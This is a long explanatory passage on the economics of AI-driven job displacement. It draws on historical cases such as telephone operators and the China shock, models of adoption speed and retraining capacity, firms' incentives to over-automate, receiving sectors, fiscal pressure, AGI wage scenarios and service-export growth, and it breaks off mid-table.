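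Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women who were already operators by linking census records ten years apart. They used family trees from a genealogy website to find women who had changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods, in cities that had switched and cities that hadn't.

| | Women already working as operators, ten years later | Young women who came of age afterwards |
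|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | Down 4 percentage points (7 for those over 25) | No detectable change |
| Pay of those with jobs | 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation | Typical pay of their occupations down 1% |

Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a switch. The share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points, and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points. Typists and secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. The youngest women were more likely to end up in restaurants. Wages in these other occupations showed no sign of falling, but the data are too thin to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

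For new entrants, then, the telephone switch passed the existence test and nearly passed the tests of pay and pace. Women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, did much worse. A government survey in 1933 traced 78 displaced operators a year after they lost their jobs. The phone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work in other industries, but many had been unemployed for a while and then earned less.

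Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. But young women's employment did fall after a switch in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, so such a recovery seems to depend on a reasonably healthy economy.

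The operators are a good comparison for call-center workers because the numbers are similar. Operators made up about 2% of American women's employment in the 1920s, according to an earlier version of the study by Feigenbaum and Gross. Customer service representatives held 1.7% of all American jobs in 2017, and general office clerks another 1.9%. But a mechanical switch could only connect calls, so a young woman who would have become an operator could become a typist instead. AI can do much of the work of call-center agents, clerks and typists, so the closest alternatives may be shrinking at the same time.

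The change was also slow at the national level. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, finds that AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching because the operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did. The machines also paid for themselves only in larger markets at first. Companies adopting AI face some of the same obstacles, such as connecting it to their back-office systems, but they rarely have to rebuild a physical network.

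### Lasting losses of pay

The American census didn't record income until 1940, so the best evidence on displaced workers' pay comes from later layoffs. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania's administrative records from the 1970s and 1980s. They studied people who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left while it was cutting much of its workforce. These workers' earnings dropped sharply, partly recovered, and five years later were still about 25% below those of similar workers who had kept their jobs. Even people who found work at similar firms lost a lot, so the losses didn't come only from changing industry.

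Later estimates vary with place and timing. Couch and Placzek (2010) repeated the analysis for Connecticut and found losses of up to about 15% after six years. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied one method to seven European countries and found that workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much as workers in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of them found another job.

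Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that American men lost a total of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. That losses double when many others are also looking for work is some of the best evidence that the speed of displacement matters. But employers also hire less in a recession, which might not be true during an AI boom.

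Pay losses look smaller in recent survey data. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, calculates that in January 2024, Americans who had lost a job and found another were earning on average about 95% of their old weekly pay if they were aged 20–34, 92% if they were 35–54 and 74% if they were 55–67. But these figures leave out everyone who was still without work. They also don't account for the raises that most of these workers would probably have had if they had stayed in their old jobs.

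### When the jobs come back but the workers don't

Low-paid service jobs have taken in many workers during earlier waves of automation. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Dorn, 2013) covers 1980 to 2005, when computers took over much of the routine work in offices and factories. The share of working hours in jobs such as cleaning, serving food and caring for people at home rose by about 30%, and it rose most in places that had started with a lot of routine work.

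Pay in these service jobs also rose, whereas an influx of displaced workers alone would probably have lowered it. Autor and Dorn argue that computers made goods cheaper while people still wanted services that no machine could provide, which is the case described earlier in which goods and services are complements. But the pay was still low, so a bookkeeper who became a home health aide would usually have earned less. Autor and Dorn compared places rather than following individuals, so their results don't show how many of the new service workers had lost routine jobs.

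Workers fared much worse under import competition from China. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American local labor markets whose industries were exposed to different degrees between 1990 and 2007. The more exposed areas lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people on disability and other benefits. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment in those years to Chinese imports.

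*On the Persistence of the China Shock*, a 2021 follow-up by the same three economists, estimated that 86% of the manufacturing job losses in these areas showed up as a lower overall employment rate. If services had taken in the former factory workers, total employment would not have fallen so much. The damage was still visible in 2019, nine years after the growth in imports had leveled off. It also had political effects, which matter for stability.

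*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) then followed individual workers. After 2010, the number of jobs in the exposed areas more than recovered, but the share of people with a job did not. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education, retail and hospitality, and paid relatively little. They went largely to young people and immigrants taking their first American jobs, and few former factory workers moved into them. The former factory workers mostly stayed in the area and never made up all of their lost earnings.

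Local statistics can hide this. Suppose 100 people in a town lose factory jobs that paid $50,000 a year. Ten years later, 110 young people in the town have new service jobs that pay $30,000. Employment has risen 10%, even if none of the original 100 ever worked again, but total pay has fallen by about a third.

A high rate of re-employment can mislead in a similar way. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for openings at 70% of the human wage. Of the workers dismissed, 94% eventually find another job, but unemployment still rises by about 4 percentage points, partly because AI fills openings that would otherwise have gone to people. The parameters are made up, but the simulation shows why tracking only dismissed workers can miss much of AI's effect on unemployment.

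### Pay in the sector that takes workers in

Workers who move to another sector can lower pay for the people already there, as may have happened to Chinese ride-hailing drivers. Levy Yeyati uses this formula:

new pay ÷ old pay = (workers before ÷ workers after)^(1 ÷ elasticity of labor demand)

The elasticity of labor demand measures how strongly hiring responds to pay. If it is 2, a 1% fall in pay leads employers to take on about 2% more workers.

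Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all earn $100 a day. AI takes over the jobs of 10 of them, and all 10 move into the sector that employs the other 90. That sector's workforce grows from 90 to 100, so the ratio of its old workforce to its new one is 0.9.

| Elasticity of labor demand | Change in pay | Total daily pay in the sector (originally $9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.0% | $9,000 |
| 1.5 | −6.8% | $9,322 |
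| 2 | −5.1% | $9,487 |

When the elasticity is 1, 100 people share the same total pay that 90 people shared before, so the 10 newcomers' wages come entirely out of the pay of the original 90, whose jobs AI did not automate.

The formula holds only if nothing else raises demand for the sector's work. If AI makes other things cheaper and people spend the savings on this sector, pay could fall less or even rise, as it did in the service jobs that Autor and Dorn studied. That demand may take years to build, so a sudden inflow of workers is more likely to reduce pay than a gradual one.

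### A model of faster adoption

Levy Yeyati's model compares two economies in which AI eventually takes over the same amount of work, but at different speeds.

In the model, AI eventually automates 35% of all labor tasks, and firms have adopted a tenth of that at the start. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Going from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. Both paths displace another 31.5% of the workforce, but at the peak, 2.6% of the workforce loses its job each year on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one.

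Displaced workers then need retraining or other help to find a new job. This requires instructors, course places and counselors, which a country takes time to add. In the main scenario, retraining and other help can return at most 2.6% of the workforce to work each year, the same as peak yearly displacement on the slow path.

When more people lose their jobs than the system can handle, a queue forms. Without a queue, a worker takes about nine and a half months on average to get through. The table shows what the model's formula gives as the queue grows.

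| Workers in the queue (% of workforce) | Workers who get through per year (% of workforce) | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 years |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Doubling the queue from 5% to 10% of the workforce hardly increases the number of people who get through, so most of the extra people make everyone wait longer.

Those who get through join the receiving sector, where pay falls according to the formula above, with a labor demand elasticity of 1.5. On the fast path they arrive over a shorter period, so pay falls sooner.

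Finally, people in the queue can leave the labor force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. They do so when leaving is worth more to them than staying, so longer waits and lower pay at the end of them lead more people to leave. On the slow path, 8.0% of displaced workers leave for good, compared with 26.0% on the fast path. That is about 2.5% and 8% of the whole workforce, respectively.

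Pay in the receiving sector ends up higher on the fast path because fewer people are left to compete for work there. By the formula, pay ends about 22% below its original level on the slow path and 18% below it on the fast path. Average pay in the receiving sector would therefore be a poor measure of how well the transition went, since it would be higher when more people had given up.

### What the result depends on

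Some of the model's inputs come from data, while others are scenarios.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displaced workers who leave on the slow path | 8.0% | Set to match an American survey from January 2024 |
| How strongly leaving responds to worse prospects | – | Effects of longer unemployment benefits in the United States, plus an assumption that a quarter of exits last |
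| Time to get through without a queue | About 9.5 months | American federal training records |
| Work that AI eventually automates | 35% | Assumed |
| Retraining capacity | 2.6% of the workforce per year | Assumed |
| Elasticity of labor demand in the receiving sector | 1.5 | Assumed |

The 8.0% is therefore a starting point that Levy Yeyati chose, and only the rise to 26.0% is a result. The survey behind the 8.0% is also a rough guide, because it recorded who was out of the labor force at the time of the interview, not whether they stayed out. The rate ranges from about 4% for the youngest group to 18% for the oldest, but the model treats all displaced workers alike when they decide whether to leave the labor force.

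The level of exit depends heavily on retraining capacity, which nobody has measured. If capacity is halved, exit is 24.4% with slow adoption and 45.3% with fast adoption. Faster adoption adds about 20 percentage points whether or not capacity is halved.

In the United States, 2.6% of the workforce would be about 4.5 million people a year. The main federal program trained only 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 program year. Most people who lose a job find another without such a program, so the model's capacity has to represent everything that gets people back to work, including employers' own training and ordinary job searching. Some of these routes may become crowded much less easily than classrooms do.

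### The case for adopting AI quickly

Slow adoption also delays cheaper services and higher output for everyone. On the model's fast path, productivity gains arrive about six years sooner on average. If AI eventually raises output by 10%, reaching that level six years sooner is worth about 60% of a year's output, before discounting later gains. That could pay for a lot of help for displaced workers, if governments chose to use it that way.

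Levy Yeyati calculates that the remaining productivity gain must be at least 12.0% for the fast path to be better than the slow one, if only market output counts. The threshold falls to 7.2% if the time people gain by leaving work is valued at 58% of the earnings they give up, an estimate from an experiment with job applicants.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the gain, which are 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest passes the 7.2% threshold, and none reaches 12.0%. The two larger estimates are based on OECD work from 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now, so the true gain could well be higher. But more capable AI would probably also displace more people. If it eventually automates 45% of work instead of 35%, the lower threshold rises from 7.2% to 9.9%.

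More retraining capacity strengthens the case for speed. With twice the main scenario's capacity, the threshold falls to 3.4%, and even the middle estimate is enough to meet it. Very low capacity also somewhat weakens the case for slowing down. The threshold peaks at 9.0% with half the main scenario's capacity, then falls to 7.6% with a sixth of it, because so many people would leave the labor force even on the slow path.

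These thresholds give a dollar lost by a displaced clerk the same weight as a dollar gained by a shareholder. Anyone who gives more weight to the clerk's loss should require a larger gain before favoring the fast path, unless the winners actually compensate the losers.

### Why firms may automate too much

Even if slower adoption were better overall, an individual firm would have little reason to wait. In Levy Yeyati's model, one more displacement at the slow path's peak causes losses worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and the other 1.29 fall on other displaced workers, who wait longer or give up as a result. If the displacement came five years later, the loss to others would be only 0.46 years. Most employers would ignore that difference because they don't pay for it.

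*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes another cost that firms impose on each other. Displaced workers are also customers, and they spend less when they lose income.

Suppose seven firms compete in one industry. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating a task. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, leaving them $70 worse off. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, its sales fall by $35. The seven firms share this loss equally, at $5 each.

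The firm that automated the task is therefore $65 better off, while the seven firms together gain only $35. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. A firm keeps automating until the added difficulty costs it $65, but the industry as a whole would do best if each firm stopped at $35. As a result, the firms automate almost twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

Knowing this doesn't help firms, because one that holds back on automation still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it also gives up the savings. In the model, both workers and owners end up worse off than if all the firms had automated less. A monopolist wouldn't have this problem, because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

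The size of the problem depends on how much income displaced workers recover. This table uses the same costs but a very large number of firms.

| Share of lost income that workers recover | Lost sales per automated task | Automation compared with the best level for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | 3.5 times |
| 30% | $35 | 2 times |
| 75% | $12.50 | 1.2 times |
| 100% | $0 | The same |

The long-run losses that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found roughly match the 75% row, where the excess is fairly small. In the first years after a layoff, or if AI displaced so many people that few could find work, the economy would be closer to the upper rows. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because they would capture only part of the extra spending.

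Retraining and wage insurance (payments that top up a displaced worker's lower new wage) shrink the problem by raising the share of income that people recover. A universal basic income helps people who lose their jobs, but in the model neither it nor a tax on profits changes how much a firm gains by automating one more task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favor a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes for rival firms. The tax would be $30 per task in the example with seven firms.

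The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend some, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear. If owners in the seven-firm example spent half their profits there, each firm would stop at about $61 instead of $65, still far above the $35 that would be best for the industry. The model also counts dollars rather than goods, so it understates how much people gain when more productive AI lowers prices.

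Economists could test the model by checking whether profits fall after competing firms cut large numbers of staff. Cheaper production normally raises profits, at least for a while, so a fall would be hard to explain without some loss of demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement hasn't yet been large or fast enough for this test, and they suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

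## Which sectors could take workers next, and what if none can

The share of lost income that displaced workers recover depends heavily on which other employers are hiring. In the United States over the past two years, those have mostly been hospitals, clinics and home care agencies.

### Where American jobs have grown

American job growth nearly stopped in 2025, when payrolls rose by an average of 15,000 a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Growth has partly recovered since. In this table, the figures for the year to January come from the think tank CEPR (2026), and those for the year to October come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

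| | Year to January 2026 | Year to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +359,000 | +885,000 |
| Health care | +437,000 | +377,000 |
| Individual and family services | +313,000 | +149,000 |
| Restaurants and bars | +154,000 | +57,000 |
| Construction | +44,000 | +124,000 |
| Manufacturing | −83,000 | +78,000 |

Health care and individual and family services, which include home help for old and disabled people, together added 750,000 jobs in the year to January, more than twice the net national gain. All other employers combined lost about 390,000 jobs, including 324,000 in the federal government. By October, job growth had spread to more industries, and these two categories accounted for about 60% of it.

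The October total looks better than it should because it starts from a month in which payrolls fell by 140,000. Revisions have removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that unemployment was still only 4.0%.

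Some industries with many AI-exposed jobs shrank in the year to October. Insurers lost 90,000 jobs (3.0%), and business support services, which include call centers, lost 21,000 (3.3%). But legal services gained 23,000. These figures don't show whether AI caused any of the changes.

Job growth in care is also slowing. Employment in health care and social assistance rose by 2.9% in the year to March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health care and social assistance employment increased by 2.9 percent* (2026), but by only 2.2%, or 519,000 jobs, in the year to October. About 16.2 million Americans work in office and administrative support, so a 3.2% fall in a year would eliminate about as many jobs as care added in the year to October. Hiring in care could therefore offset a slow decline in office work, but probably not a fast one, especially since many of the new jobs go to people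 just starting work.

### What these sectors offer

This table shows average pay in October 2026 for workers who don't supervise others, and the percentage of all employees who are women.

| Sector | Hourly pay | Weekly pay | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | $45.77 | $1,634 | 41% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | $39.06 | $1,461 | 54% |
| Construction | $39.70 | $1,592 | 14% |
| Private education and health services | $33.74 | $1,073 | 77% |
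| Leisure and hospitality | $21.40 | $516 | 53% |

Someone who leaves an average job in finance for an average one in education or health loses 27% of their weekly pay. In hospitality, where people work only 24 hours a week on average, the loss is 65%. Call-center workers would lose less because they earn less. The American average for them, quoted earlier, is $2,866 a month, or about $661 a week, so even in a hospitality job their pay would fall by only 22%.

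**Health and social care.** Demand grows as people live longer and get richer. Almost anyone can become a home-care aide after a short course, but aides earn far less than the average in the table. Nurses earn much more, but need years of study and a license. A displaced clerk can therefore find care work quickly, but rarely care work that pays well. Government programs such as Medicare and Medicaid pay for much of this care, and private insurers and families pay for most of the rest.

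**Education.** Schools and colleges have lost jobs overall lately. In the year to October, local governments cut 30,000 education jobs and states cut 12,000, while private schools and colleges added only 6,000. Demand for staff depends largely on the number of children and the class sizes governments will pay for. Teachers usually need a degree and a license, though classroom assistants need fewer qualifications.

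**Construction and skilled trades.** Construction is the only one of these destinations that pays better than finance. But all of its growth came from non-residential building and civil engineering, which added 165,000 jobs while homebuilding lost 40,000. Companies and governments pay for most of these projects and can stop when money gets tight. The figures don't separate data centers from other buildings, so it's unclear how many of the jobs depend on the AI boom. Laborers can start at once, while electricians and plumbers usually spend four or five years as paid apprentices. The work is also hard to take up at 55, and the industry has never employed many women, who hold more than half of the jobs in finance.

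**Hospitality.** Restaurants and hotels require the least training, but their customers pay out of their own pockets, so a café near an insurance office loses business when the insurer lays off its clerks. Workers already compete for these jobs, with unemployment at 6.2% among hospitality workers, compared with 3.0% in education and health services. The sector as a whole added only 16,000 jobs in the year to October because arts, entertainment and recreation shrank while restaurants grew.

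### Why care and education depend on public budgets

In most rich countries, taxes pay for most care and education, so employment in these sectors depends on what governments can afford. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether growth from AI would make these services easier to pay for in the European Union.

Their model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defense, education, health and social work. Employees' pay makes up 46% of value added in the market sector and 78% in public services. Governments tax labor income at about 37% and capital income at about 20%. Automation in the market sector then affects public budgets in three steps:

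1. **Wages rise.** Firms cut costs by using capital for more tasks. They expand, and compete for workers to do the tasks that remain.
2. **Public services become more expensive.** This is cost disease again, since wages make up most of what schools and hospitals spend.
3. **Tax revenue lags behind the economy.** Capital income grows faster than wages, and governments tax it less.

In the main scenario, AI automates 5% of all market-sector tasks, or about 11% of those that people still do. It automates half as many tasks in public services, where regulation, people's preference for human care and the mix of tasks are likely to slow automation. Wages rise by 2.8%, the cost of providing a given public service rises by 1.5%, and the economy grows by 12–14%.

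The effect on the deficit depends on how much governments expand services. The last column below uses the model's labor demand formula and the published results. Before automation, the share is 27.4%.

| What governments do | Growth in public services | Change in deficit (points of value added) | Share of workers in public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep services the same | 0% | −1.5 | 26.2% |
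| Expand them without raising the deficit | 7.3% | 0 | 28.1% |
| Meet all of the growth in demand | 11.3% | +0.9 | 29.1% |

Public services take in workers only if governments let them grow. If governments keep services as they are, automation reduces the number of people needed to run them, and the sector lets workers go.

Cost disease accounts for less than 0.1 points of the 0.9-point increase in the deficit. Nearly all of the increase comes from the tax base. About 4.5% of the economy's income shifts from labor to capital, and governments collect 17 cents less on each euro that shifts, or 0.8 points in total. Automating public services as fast as the market sector doesn't help if governments still meet all demand, because the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital.

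The result is worse if foreigners own the new capital, as they might if Europe buys its AI from American companies. If they pay no tax on it in Europe, the deficit rises by 2.9 points even when services stay the same. If they do pay, it rises by 0.2 points when services stay the same and by 0.8 when they keep up with demand.

Bastani and colleagues present these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts. They assume that everyone who loses a task finds other work, so the deficit includes no extra spending on the unemployed. They also assume that investors supply as much capital as firms want. If capital is fixed, wages fall instead of rising.

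Governments could close the gap by taxing capital more. They could also let pensions and other benefits rise only with prices or wages, which would save 1.5–2.0 points as the economy grows. Pensioners would in effect pay for the extra nurses by getting a smaller share of the economy's income.

### New kinds of work

All of the sectors above already exist. The figure quoted earlier, that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did jobs that hadn't existed in 1940, comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. They identified the job titles that the Census Bureau added each decade to the lists it uses to classify people's work.

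Their other findings are less reassuring. New work appeared where technology made an occupation's output more valuable or where demand was growing, but automation slowed its growth. Much of the new work from 1940 to 1980 was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, but since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Automation has also reduced demand for labor more over the last four decades than it did before, and the benefit from technologies that support workers hasn't grown to offset this.

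New work also spread slowly. It took 78 years to reach 60% of jobs, which is equivalent to about 1.2% of the remaining older jobs shifting to new work each year. New work would have to spread several times faster to keep up with peak displacement under fast adoption in Levy Yeyati's model.

The pattern also depends on people keeping new tasks for a long time before machines can do them. Suppose new tasks that employ 2% of the workforce appear every year. Such tasks would employ 40% of workers at any one time if people kept each one for 20 years, but only 4% if people kept each one for two years.

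People used to have a long head start in new kinds of work because engineers had to design each machine for a particular job. A general AI system might learn a new office task as soon as there are enough examples of it. It might learn early to check the output of other AI systems, which is one of the new tasks that Danish chatbot users reported. People should keep an advantage for longer in work that leaves few records or needs skilled hands. New work will probably keep appearing, but the experience since 1940 doesn't show that people will do it.

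### When machines can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people do, using machines for physical work. In this scenario, each kind of work takes a finite amount of computing power (compute), and the total supply of compute keeps growing.

Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Energy production, food production and logistics are possible examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, the arts and customer support.

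In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose AI ran the power plants and only people delivered goods. Power production could grow along with compute, but deliveries couldn't. Deliveries would become more and more valuable until it was worth using compute for them as well.

After that, the cost of compute limits wages. If the compute needed to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $15, a bookkeeper can charge $14 but not $16. Some supplementary jobs may still be done only by people, but only because they charge too little for automation to be worthwhile. Customer support jobs could survive this way and pass the existence test, but still pay too little.

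Total wages stop growing with the economy, so labor's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose workers and owners of compute each earn $100 billion. If the supply of compute then doubles ten times and wages stay the same, labor's share falls from 50% to 0.1%.

This doesn't necessarily make workers poorer in absolute terms. Restrepo shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. But that argument can fail if they have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. It also covers only total wages, so particular groups of workers can still lose.

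Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, AI automates tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, some tasks always remain, and wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. If there is a limit, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment, leaving too many workers for the available capital. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes versions in which full automation takes 20 years and 5 years.

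The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages before it, and wages can rise and fall a lot in between. As long as a group of workers has one essential task that AI can't do, their skill is scarce and they may earn a great deal. If a software breakthrough automates that task, their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that could replace them. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout, although each group may have periods of falling pay. Part of the remaining disagreement is probably because Restrepo's separate economy needs only people, while the workers in Korinek and Suh's model also need capital, which automation uses up.

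Both models let workers move to whatever tasks remain. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI investment and automation affect growth, lets users choose between two extremes. Workers whose tasks are automated either all move smoothly to other tasks (perfect reallocation) or all leave the workforce for good (complete displacement).

Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over ten tasks, and every product needs equal amounts of all ten. AI then takes over five of the tasks and can do as much of them as anyone wants.

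| | Workers on each remaining task | People without work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect reallocation | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Complete displacement | 10 | 50 | 100 |

If nobody moves, output doesn't grow, because the five human tasks limit it. Owners of AI therefore also benefit when displaced workers find new jobs. Past experience lies between full reallocation and none. Young women who would have become telephone operators were near full reallocation, while American factory workers displaced by Chinese imports were closer to none. *GATE* leaves out partial reallocation because it would make the model much more complicated, and it also leaves out new tasks. If AI took over all ten tasks, workers would have no tasks to move to, so the choice between the two assumptions would no longer matter.

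### Three reasons people might keep some jobs

Even if AI could do everything, people might keep some jobs because they are cheaper than AI, because the law requires a person, or because customers prefer one. Each reason affects pay differently.

Low pay protects a job only while hiring the worker costs less than using the machine. A Filipino driver could cost less than a robotaxi, for example, but if robotaxis get cheaper, the driver's pay has to fall too.

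**Legal requirements** to use human workers can protect jobs even when machines are much cheaper, and a limited supply of licenses can keep pay high. But a rule protects only the part of the job it covers. If a pharmacist must approve every prescription, software can still prepare hundreds for one pharmacist to sign. Governments can also change the rule, and the pressure to do so grows with the amount automation would save.

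**Preference for human workers** could last longest, but its effect on pay depends on its strength. Suppose an AI tutor costs $2 an hour and parents would pay $10 more for a human one. A human tutor can charge up to $12. If parents wouldn't accept an AI tutor at any price, the AI's price wouldn't limit what human tutors could charge, and their pay could rise with parents' incomes, as musicians' pay does in Baumol's horn quintet example.

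Restrepo doubts that many preferences for human workers are so strong. On this view, enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because they wanted a human one. This is persuasive for diagnosis, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for live music or companionship, where the person is a large part of what the customer pays for. Restrepo expects live performance and hospitality to be among the jobs that people may keep.

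Someone still has to be able to pay for these services. If most income goes to the owners of compute, jobs that exist because customers prefer people will depend on how much human service those owners want to buy, or on governments spreading the income more widely. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the income from it.

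## Exporting services as a route to growth

A country can grow by selling services abroad even if its own people have little to spend. That made service exports attractive to governments that could no longer count on factories for jobs. AI can now do some of the same work, so exporting services may stop being a route to growth before most countries have made much progress with it.

### Why governments stopped counting on factories

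Manufacturing's share of employment now peaks at a lower level, and at a lower income per person, than it did in the countries that industrialized early. *Premature deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2016) documents this with data for 42 countries from around 1950 onward.

Rodrik finds that manufacturing's share of employment peaks when annual income per person is between $4,700 and $7,900, in 1990 dollars. Its share of output at current prices peaks later, between $6,600 and $14,500. Its share of output at constant prices, which best tracks the quantity of goods produced, doesn't peak at any income in the data.

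Rodrik attributes the trend to labor-saving technology and globalization. Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods mostly avoided it, but it was especially strong in Latin America. In a similar analysis, Liu found that manufacturing's share of employment was 6.3 percentage points lower in the 2000s than in the 1960s for countries with the same population and income.

Few countries have grown fast for long without factories. According to Rodrik, most countries that grew by at least 4.5% a year for three decades were industrializing rapidly at the time. Examples include Spain and Portugal in the 1950s and 1960s, and South Korea and Taiwan later. The exceptions were mainly small countries rich in natural resources, such as Botswana. Better schools and institutions can produce slow or moderate growth without industrialization, but he argues that catching up quickly requires it.

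### The turn to service exports

Tradable services seemed to offer a replacement for manufacturing because they too can be sold worldwide. Many countries also had a growing supply of graduates who needed work. College enrollment worldwide rose from 14% in 1990 to 42% in 2022, according to *Will Generative AI make good jobs harder to find?*, a World Bank blog post by Liu and Christine Zhenwei Qiang. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than a fifth of people under 30 with qualifications beyond secondary school are unemployed. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to become regional centers for service exports, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

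But these services have never employed many people in poorer countries. The services Liu calls high-skill (information and communication, finance, and professional services) employ 13–20% of workers in high-income countries, 6–10% in upper-middle-income countries and at most 4% in poorer ones. Even in India and the Philippines, which are known for exporting such services, they employ no more than about 3%. That figure excludes most call centers, which count as administrative support.

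Exporting services also seems to create fewer jobs than exporting goods. Liu compared countries with similar populations and incomes between 2000 and 2023. Manufacturing's share of employment was 4.4 percentage points higher in countries whose strongest exports were manufactured goods than in other countries. The equivalent difference for high-skill services was only 1.0 percentage point.

### A model with two kinds of services

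Liu's model divides the economy into agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. Labor is the only input, everyone has a job, and workers can move freely between sectors, so they all earn the same wage. The simplest version has no foreign trade.

Demand depends on prices and income. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between the four sectors is 0.5, so they are complements. For each sector, ε measures how strongly demand for its output rises with real income. Low-skill services have the highest ε because they include health care, education, housing and travel, on which people spend much more as they get richer.

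A sector's share of employment then changes like this:

growth in employment share = (ε − σ) × growth in real income − (1 − σ) × growth in output per worker

The first part, the income effect, draws workers in. The second, the price effect, pushes them out because fewer workers can produce what customers want. The table shows Liu's values and the growth in real income at which the two effects cancel out.

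| Sector | ε | Yearly growth in output per worker | Employment share rises if real income grows by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.5 | 8% | Never rises |
| Manufacturing | 1.4 | 4% | 2.2% a year |
| High-skill services | 1.6 | 2% | 0.91% a year |
| Low-skill services | 1.8 | 1% | 0.38% a year |

Income grows quickly at first, so all three sectors outside agriculture gain workers. But as workers leave farming, sectors with slow productivity growth make up more of the economy, and income growth falls. Manufacturing's share starts to shrink when income growth drops below 2.2% a year, and the share of high-skill services does too when it drops below 0.91%. Income growth approaches 0.38% but stays above it, so low-skill services keep gaining workers.

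In the baseline simulation, which has no AI, agriculture's share of workers falls from 90% to 2% over 100 years. Manufacturing peaks at 17% of employment in year 28. High-skill services rise from 1% to a peak of 8% in year 60, then fall to 7%. Low-skill services grow from 4% to 83%.

High-skill services therefore rise to a peak and then decline, as manufacturing does, even without AI. Liu warns of premature de-professionalization, in which AI will make the peak earlier and lower.

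### Three scenarios for AI

In the first scenario, AI raises productivity growth in high-skill services from 2% to 3% a year and changes nothing else. The share of workers in these services then rises only while real income grows by more than 1.36% a year, so the share starts falling sooner.

In the second scenario, AI also raises productivity growth in the other sectors, from 8% to 8.4% in agriculture, from 4% to 4.4% in manufacturing and from 1% to 1.4% in low-skill services.

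In the third scenario, new products change what people want. Demand for high-skill services responds more to income (ε rises from 1.6 to 1.7), and buyers switch more readily between sectors (σ rises from 0.5 to 0.6).

Liu reports the baseline results and the income gains in this table. The other numbers come from solving the model's equations with the same inputs.

| | High-skill services at their peak | Year of peak | High-skill services in year 100 | Low-skill services in year 100 | Real income in year 100, compared with baseline |
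|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8% | 60 | 7% | 83% | – |
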